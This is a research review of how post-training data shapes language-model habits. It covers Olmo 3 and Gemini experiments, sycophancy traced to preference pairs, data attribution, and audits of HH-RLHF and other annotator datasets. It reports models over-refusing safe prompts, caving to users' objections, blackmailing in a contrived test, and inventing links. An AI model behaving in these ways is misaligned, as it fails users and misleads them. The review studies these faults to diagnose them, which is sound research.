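They also trained a model only on coding problems, and it picked up the same habits, including the liberal lean and the tendency to present both sides. Bold type and validating feelings were less prominent, and refusal did not increase. When they added the examples that the probe or the judge had ranked highest for refusal, the model began to refuse. Refusal is therefore the clearest case of a behavior that depends on identifiable examples.

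### Are the habits taught or only brought out?

Rosser and Lee consider two explanations. Training may teach each habit through weak hints spread over most of the data, so that no small group of examples is responsible. Or the habits may already be part of an assistant persona in the starting model, and almost any chat-like training makes the model adopt that persona.

For Olmo 3, the researchers lean toward the second explanation. Mid-training included 100 billion tokens of mathematics, code, instructions and reasoning, some from an older post-training dataset that the makers of the SFT data also reused. When the researchers started the mid-trained model's reasoning with the word "Okay", it moved toward the SFT model on nearly every behavior, sometimes matching it. The word can't have taught the model a political outlook, so the model must already have had one. The two models still differed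 on refusal, bold type and validating feelings, the same behaviors that were weaker after training on code alone.

Vetter and colleagues linked misaligned personas to web documents, which suggests that the examples responsible for emergent misalignment can also be found. But they did not retrain a model without those documents to see whether the personas would still form.

Validating feelings fits this explanation less well. The tests suggested that SFT had taught the habit, yet filtering did little to reduce it. When Rosser and Lee repeated the experiment on a version of Olmo 3 without mid-training, filtering worked somewhat better, especially for this habit. Some of that improvement may not be real, because models that scored lower on the behaviors often scored lower as assistants too.

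The clearest case of a cause spread across many examples comes from preference data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* measures how often a model gives a correct answer and then abandons it when the user objects. In Olmo 3, this rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO. Only 11 of about 260,000 preference pairs included a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model giving in wrongly. The researchers used the probe method that had worked on Olmo 2 to remove up to 60,000 pairs, but the model remained just as sycophantic.

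The choice of models that wrote the answers caused the sycophancy. In the Qwen pairs, which make up about half the dataset, the model that wrote the chosen answers was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the one that wrote the rejected answers. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, and reversing all the labels lowered it to 0.6%. Every pair apparently carried a little of the difference between the two models. About 75,000 random pairs were enough to produce the full effect, so developers could delete over 70% of the dataset at random without reducing the sycophancy.

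This redundancy also makes the scores less reliable. An influence function estimates the effect of changing the weight of a single example, but if thousands of others have a similar effect, removing one makes almost no difference. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) lists redundancy as one reason attribution performs poorly. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that several studies of language models found only a weak relationship between influence estimates and the actual effects of deleting or reweighting data.

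### Replacing examples instead of deleting them

Deleting examples can leave a gap in coverage, which the model may fill with whatever the rest of the data implies. Google DeepMind tested this on its Gemini models. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a sensible stage to examine because in Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* (2026), models trained with only pretraining and SFT behaved much like the finished models on most safety tests.

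Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) describes training the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on answers to 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data. When a larger Gemini model wrote the answers, the trained model doubted that the year was 2026 and sometimes resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. Both traits were largely absent when the answers came from Olmo's original data or from two other models.

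The researchers then selected the 734 prompts for which either Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date. Deleting these prompts and keeping Gemini's answers for the rest had almost no effect on the confusion about dates, but keeping the prompts and replacing Gemini's answers with Olmo's eliminated the confusion. The results were the same for blackmail, using 540 prompts that involved role-play. The replacements give the model examples of how to respond when a date comes up, whereas after a deletion it has to generalize from thousands of other Gemini answers.

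Swapping labels in the Olmo 2 data also worked better than deleting the pairs, probably for a similar reason. Swapping a pair's labels trains the model against the habit, while deleting the pair only stops it from reinforcing the habit. This may also be why removing the pairs with links from Dolci left most of the invented links in place.

Replacing the demonstrations doesn't work for every trait. A third trait, expressing distress when a user keeps rejecting Gemini's answers, hardly depended on which model wrote the demonstrations, although it weakened when the prompts changed. Developers also need a source of answers without the trait, and that source will have other traits.

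### When should filtering work?

The negative result on Olmo 3 has important limits. Rosser and Lee used about 1% of the SFT data and trained a rank-64 adapter instead of the full set of weights. Small adapters seem to favor general changes, so filtering could remove more of a behavior after full training. Their model gave usable answers in only 49% of the tests, compared with 98% for the released Olmo 3. They also picked the seven behaviors by hand. But the sycophancy experiments used the full DPO dataset, and the Gemini experiments used a different model, so a small sample or adapter can't explain all the failures.

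Filtering is most likely to work when the examples that cause a habit are few and recognizable, the rest of the data doesn't reinforce it, and the starting model doesn't already have it. Refusal in Olmo 3 and the risky financial advice in the test mixture roughly meet these conditions. The compliance habit in Olmo 2 came close to meeting them, since many of the responsible pairs clearly rewarded compliance, but reducing the habit by 63% with the probe took 30,000 deletions. Filtering is unlikely to do much about a general chatbot mannerism or a trait that distinguishes the models that wrote the chosen answers from those that wrote the rejected ones.

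Developers can partly check whether removal is feasible before they run attribution. If a model learns the behavior from coding problems alone, or shows it once its response begins with "Okay", there is probably no small set of responsible examples to find. If training on a random quarter of the data produces the behavior at full strength, a filter would have to be extremely accurate or delete most of the dataset.

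*Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) tested three gradient methods on data with hidden preferences and found that they worked inconsistently across models and preferences. Removing individual tokens from training worked much better than removing whole examples. A hidden preference may affect only a few tokens in each example, so deleting the whole example also discards a lot of harmless text.

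Even a ranking that beats chance can be misleading. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) used reinforcement learning to strengthen a planted habit of answering one nonsense word with another, then looked for the rewarded answers responsible. In a closely matched earlier setup, removing those answers had reduced the habit by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing random ones had no effect, so there was a real cause to find. Ranking training steps by gradient size, without any information about the habit, was more than four times as accurate as chance and matched or beat the best attribution method in two of three runs. The attribution methods had mostly detected which steps changed the model at all, and their rankings of individual answers varied from run to run. Researchers who report a successful filter should therefore compare it with random deletion and with a ranking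 that ignores the behavior, over several training runs.

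## Who chooses the examples, and how should a reference set be documented and tested?

Once a model has learned a habit, deleting examples often won't remove it. So it helps to know, before training, who compared the answers in a preference dataset, what instructions they followed and which answers they could choose from.

### The people behind four datasets

Anthropic collected HH-RLHF from crowdworkers, as Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It hired US workers through Amazon's MTurk and others through the freelancing site Upwork. At first, about 20 workers supplied roughly 80% of the data. The researchers kept working with those whose conversations were varied and sophisticated, but didn't screen anyone by the quality of their choices between responses.

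For the helpfulness data, workers asked the model for help and chose the more helpful and honest of two answers. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful of the two, so the dataset labels the other one "chosen". They mostly relied on their own sense of what was helpful or harmful. Their choices matched the researchers' only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

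More detailed instructions don't guarantee better labels. Anthropic's longer guide told workers to be very suspicious of web links because the model often invented them, but workers still often preferred answers with links that didn't work. The usual quality check, which scores workers by how often they agree with reviewers, also failed. Workers who discussed difficult topics scored lower because the answers were harder to compare.

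Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. The UK and US samples roughly match the census in age, gender and ethnicity. Participants held two conversations with language models on any topic, two about their values and two about something controversial. They rated each answer on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect", and the researchers deliberately gave no guidelines on what makes an answer good.

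Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) describe the Community Alignment dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They paid 3,603 annotators in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India $28 to $90 an hour to choose the best of four answers. The annotators completed training and took attention tests, and people checked the written reasons for their choices.

Anyone can vote on LMArena, originally called Chatbot Arena. Voters compare two models without knowing which they are, and can pick one, declare a tie or vote that "both are bad". According to *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the site has no grading rubric because so many different people would not apply one consistently. By January 2024, about 90,000 users had cast 240,000 votes, and 77% of the conversations were in English. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports a total of over 3 million votes a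 little over a year later.

### How much do different annotators disagree?

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the US and Germany rate answers to gender-related prompts on five-point scales. Raters disagreed on 85.3% of the items, but even a 4 and a 5 counted as disagreement, so the figure makes the disagreement sound worse than it was.

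Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from a regression for ordered categories, so they most likely describe the odds of a higher rating, not the average rating. People of the same gender, ethnicity or political leaning also disagreed a great deal about toxicity. Their agreement was 0.33 to 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

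Ali and colleagues then trained seven models with DPO on ratings from different groups. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. The way the researchers combined conflicting ratings made a larger difference:

| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| The average for each item | 0.229 |
| The majority vote | 0.158 |
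| One randomly chosen rating per item | 0.146 |
| Only items on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

The last result partly reflects a lack of data, since raters agreed on only about 15% of the items. But the average rating worked much better than a randomly chosen one, even though both give one value per item. The average combines several people's judgments, so it depends less on any one person's. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models, so the results also depend on what that model rates as toxic.

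Groups can also prefer different chatbots. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the US and UK compare 28 models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over. But many lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a shift of a few places may reflect a tiny difference in quality.

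*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) collected about 23,000 judgments of which of two actions was preferable, and found that people of different nationalities, ages and genders favored the trait under study about equally often. But groups with equal averages can still disagree about individual cases. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) inferred the rules that groups of annotators seemed to follow when labeling conversations as safe or unsafe. The rules specific to one group applied more often to the conversations that group labeled differently from other groups.

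A balanced sample of annotators is useful but not enough. Using the PRISM data, Kirk and colleagues simulated letting 100 Americans choose one model for everyone. An all-White group's choice suited the whole population slightly better than a representative group's choice, but it suited non-White participants less well. Even when the most popular model's answer was among those shown, participants chose it only 45% of the time.

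### When the question or the answers change

The same people can give different results when the topic or question changes. In PRISM, the small open model Zephyr ranked high in conversations about controversial topics but not when participants could choose any topic, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. In Petrova and colleagues' study, participants declared a tie 10% of the time when choosing an overall winner and 65% when judging trust, ethics and safety. Ordinary conversations may give people little to judge safety by, so a developer who wants safety labels needs prompts that raise safety issues.

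Zhang and colleagues tested how much it matters which answers people can choose from. They first surveyed 15,000 people in the five countries and found that preferences varied widely, both between secular and traditional answers and between answers that stress self-expression and those that stress security. In English, 21 language models leaned almost entirely toward secular and self-expressive answers, which matched only 41% of people's preferences.

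They then took prompts from PRISM and had a model label the answers as someone with a given set of values would. One version of the data had answers from a single model, another had PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and the third used Community Alignment's approach of asking one model for diverse answers. Training on the first two versions hardly moved a model toward the intended values. Models fine-tuned on the third beat the original model in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. The prompts and the judge were the same throughout, so the choice of answers caused the difference.

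Annotators' standards also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined 1.26 million LMArena votes on models that had not changed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all fourteen pairs with many votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average. Individual voters also became harsher, though the study could identify them only by IP address. In 2024, however, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes stayed flat. Labels for which of two answers is better therefore seem to stay reliable longer than labels for whether an answer is acceptable.

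### An audit of HH-RLHF

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, checked what the chosen answers in HH-RLHF's harmlessness data actually contain. They read 400 conversations to develop a set of categories, then drew a random 10% of the 42,000 conversations and sorted them by hand. They did not question the workers' ideas of harm, and asked only whether the answer was an acceptable response to the provocation:

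- 11.8% were acceptable, because the model refused for safety reasons or explained why the subject was harmful.
- 44.5% were unhelpful. The model misunderstood, repeated the question or produced nonsense.
- 43.7% were harmful, and had won only because the alternative was worse.

With about 4,200 conversations, random sampling error is at most about 1.5 percentage points. The categories are less certain because only one person, an audit author, judged each conversation.

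The collection method helps explain the result. Workers continued each conversation from the more harmful answer, so later answers often followed harmful ones. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that they had rarely collected examples of how to respond well to a harmful request. The workers also had no definition of harm. Some asked about violent crime, while one asked what the model would write with alphabet soup, and both kinds of conversation count equally in training.

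Chehbouni and colleagues also found that words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmlessness prompts, and words such as "old" and "young" in the helpfulness prompts. To test the effect, they trained three small, older models with SFT and DPO on the helpfulness data alone, on the full dataset, and on a version that excluded prompts containing any of 50 such identity terms. The table shows the percentages of safe and unsafe prompts that each model refused, in that order.

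| Model | Helpfulness data only | Full dataset | Without identity terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.1 / 0.1 | 33.7 / 61.2 | 23.2 / 49.2 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1 / 1.4 | 16.0 / 44.2 | 17.2 / 39.3 |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1 / 1.0 | 26.0 / 62.5 | 21.4 / 59.3 |

The harmlessness data made all three models refuse more unsafe prompts, but also many safe ones. Some of these were probably failures to understand the question. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", and the models had learned to apologize for not understanding, much like the unhelpful answers in the data.

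In another test, they inserted each of the 50 identity terms into the same prompts. GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92% of safe prompts about African Americans and 88% of those about Hispanic people, but only 20% of those about older people. Because the rest of the prompt stayed the same, the term must have caused the difference. There is weaker evidence that the model learned this association from the imbalance in the dataset. Removing the prompts with identity terms lowered refusals for almost all the terms, but it also made the dataset smaller and lowered refusals of unsafe prompts. A comparison with random deletion would have helped separate these effects.

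The audit also covers 100 influential papers that cite HH-RLHF. Half of them mention a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, usually as a drawback of safety. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that poor data and vague goals cause much of this trade-off. Bai and colleagues partly agree, though they expect some of it to be real.

### What the makers of datasets record

Bai and colleagues published their instructions and a demographic survey of their workers, but the public comparisons don't show which worker made which choice. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a few prolific workers caused a particular fault. PRISM links each rating to a pseudonymous participant profile and comes with a data statement describing who produced the data and how. In Community Alignment, annotators explained 44% of their choices. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can measure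 disagreement directly.

LMArena doesn't record comparable detail about its voters, who change over time. In early 2024, Chinese was the second most common language, at 5%. In a release of about 136,000 votes from April to July 2025, the four most common languages were English, Polish, Russian and Chinese, according to *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026). Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government, also records how it paired the models. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) reports that users had picked the two models themselves in 19% of the decisive votes, and researchers may want to analyze those votes separately.

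When language models write the examples, developers need to know which model wrote each answer. Ai2's open release of Olmo 3 includes the individual chosen and rejected answers. Researchers could trace the model's sycophancy to a pairing of two Qwen models only because they knew which model had written each answer. OpenAI's description of ideal responses as "written by humans or existing models" would not be specific enough to trace such a cause.

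Bai and colleagues criticized private companies for making decisions about this kind of data out of public view. They suggested that an independent organization with legal, ethical and cultural expertise could create a shared dataset. Companies sometimes cite user privacy as a reason for secrecy, so Bai and colleagues also recommended keeping such datasets separate from commercial data.

### Testing a reference set

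Developers can use the following steps for preference pairs, and most also apply to demonstrations, contrastive pairs and retain sets. Some steps have stronger evidence than others.

1. Record who chose what, and when. This includes the source of the prompts, the people or models that wrote and labeled the answers, the exact instructions, and every filter. Such records have helped researchers find causes, but a record alone doesn't improve a model. Dates help most when developers also have annotators keep judging a few unchanged models. Chen and colleagues used votes on other unchanged models to correct for rising standards, which reduced the average monthly rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 to 0.19 points.

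2. Read a random sample. The HH-RLHF audit shows that this can reveal serious faults in a widely used dataset. In 300 random examples, a fault that affects 1% of the data will appear at least once with 95% probability. For a fault that affects 0.1%, the probability is only 26%, so narrow habits call for an automated search. Reading will also miss preferences hidden in number lists.

3. Balance known confounds, but keep the variation that the model needs to learn from. Balancing demonstrably removes a constant confound from a steering vector, and Zhang and colleagues' experiment shows the benefit of varied answers. Capping a trait is less reliable. PRISM's makers told the models to write no more than 50 words so that length would not influence the ratings, but longer answers still scored higher. A cap also leaves a gap in coverage.

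4. Check that a pattern holds in both halves of the data. Bai and colleagues trained separate reward models on two halves, then trained a language model against one and scored it with the other. If only the first score improves, the language model is exploiting accidents of that half. This guards against chance but not against a confound, which random halves will share. It would be sensible to put different annotators or source models in each half, though the benefit of this stricter split is untested.

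5. Build a second set independently and compare the results. Steering vectors computed from different formats can differ greatly, and so can rankings from different groups of people. Kirk and colleagues found that GPT models ranked much lower in PRISM than in Chatbot Arena, while some open models ranked higher. Such a comparison shows that a result depends on the examples, but not which set is better. PRISM and Chatbot Arena differ in their participants, topics and incentives, so developers who can afford it should change one of these at a time.

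6. Test the trained model in formats unlike the examples. This has repeatedly exposed problems that familiar tests miss, as it did after Anthropic trained Claude on cases like its own tests. A cheap version is to change one detail that shouldn't matter, as Chehbouni and colleagues did with identity terms, and see whether the answer changes.
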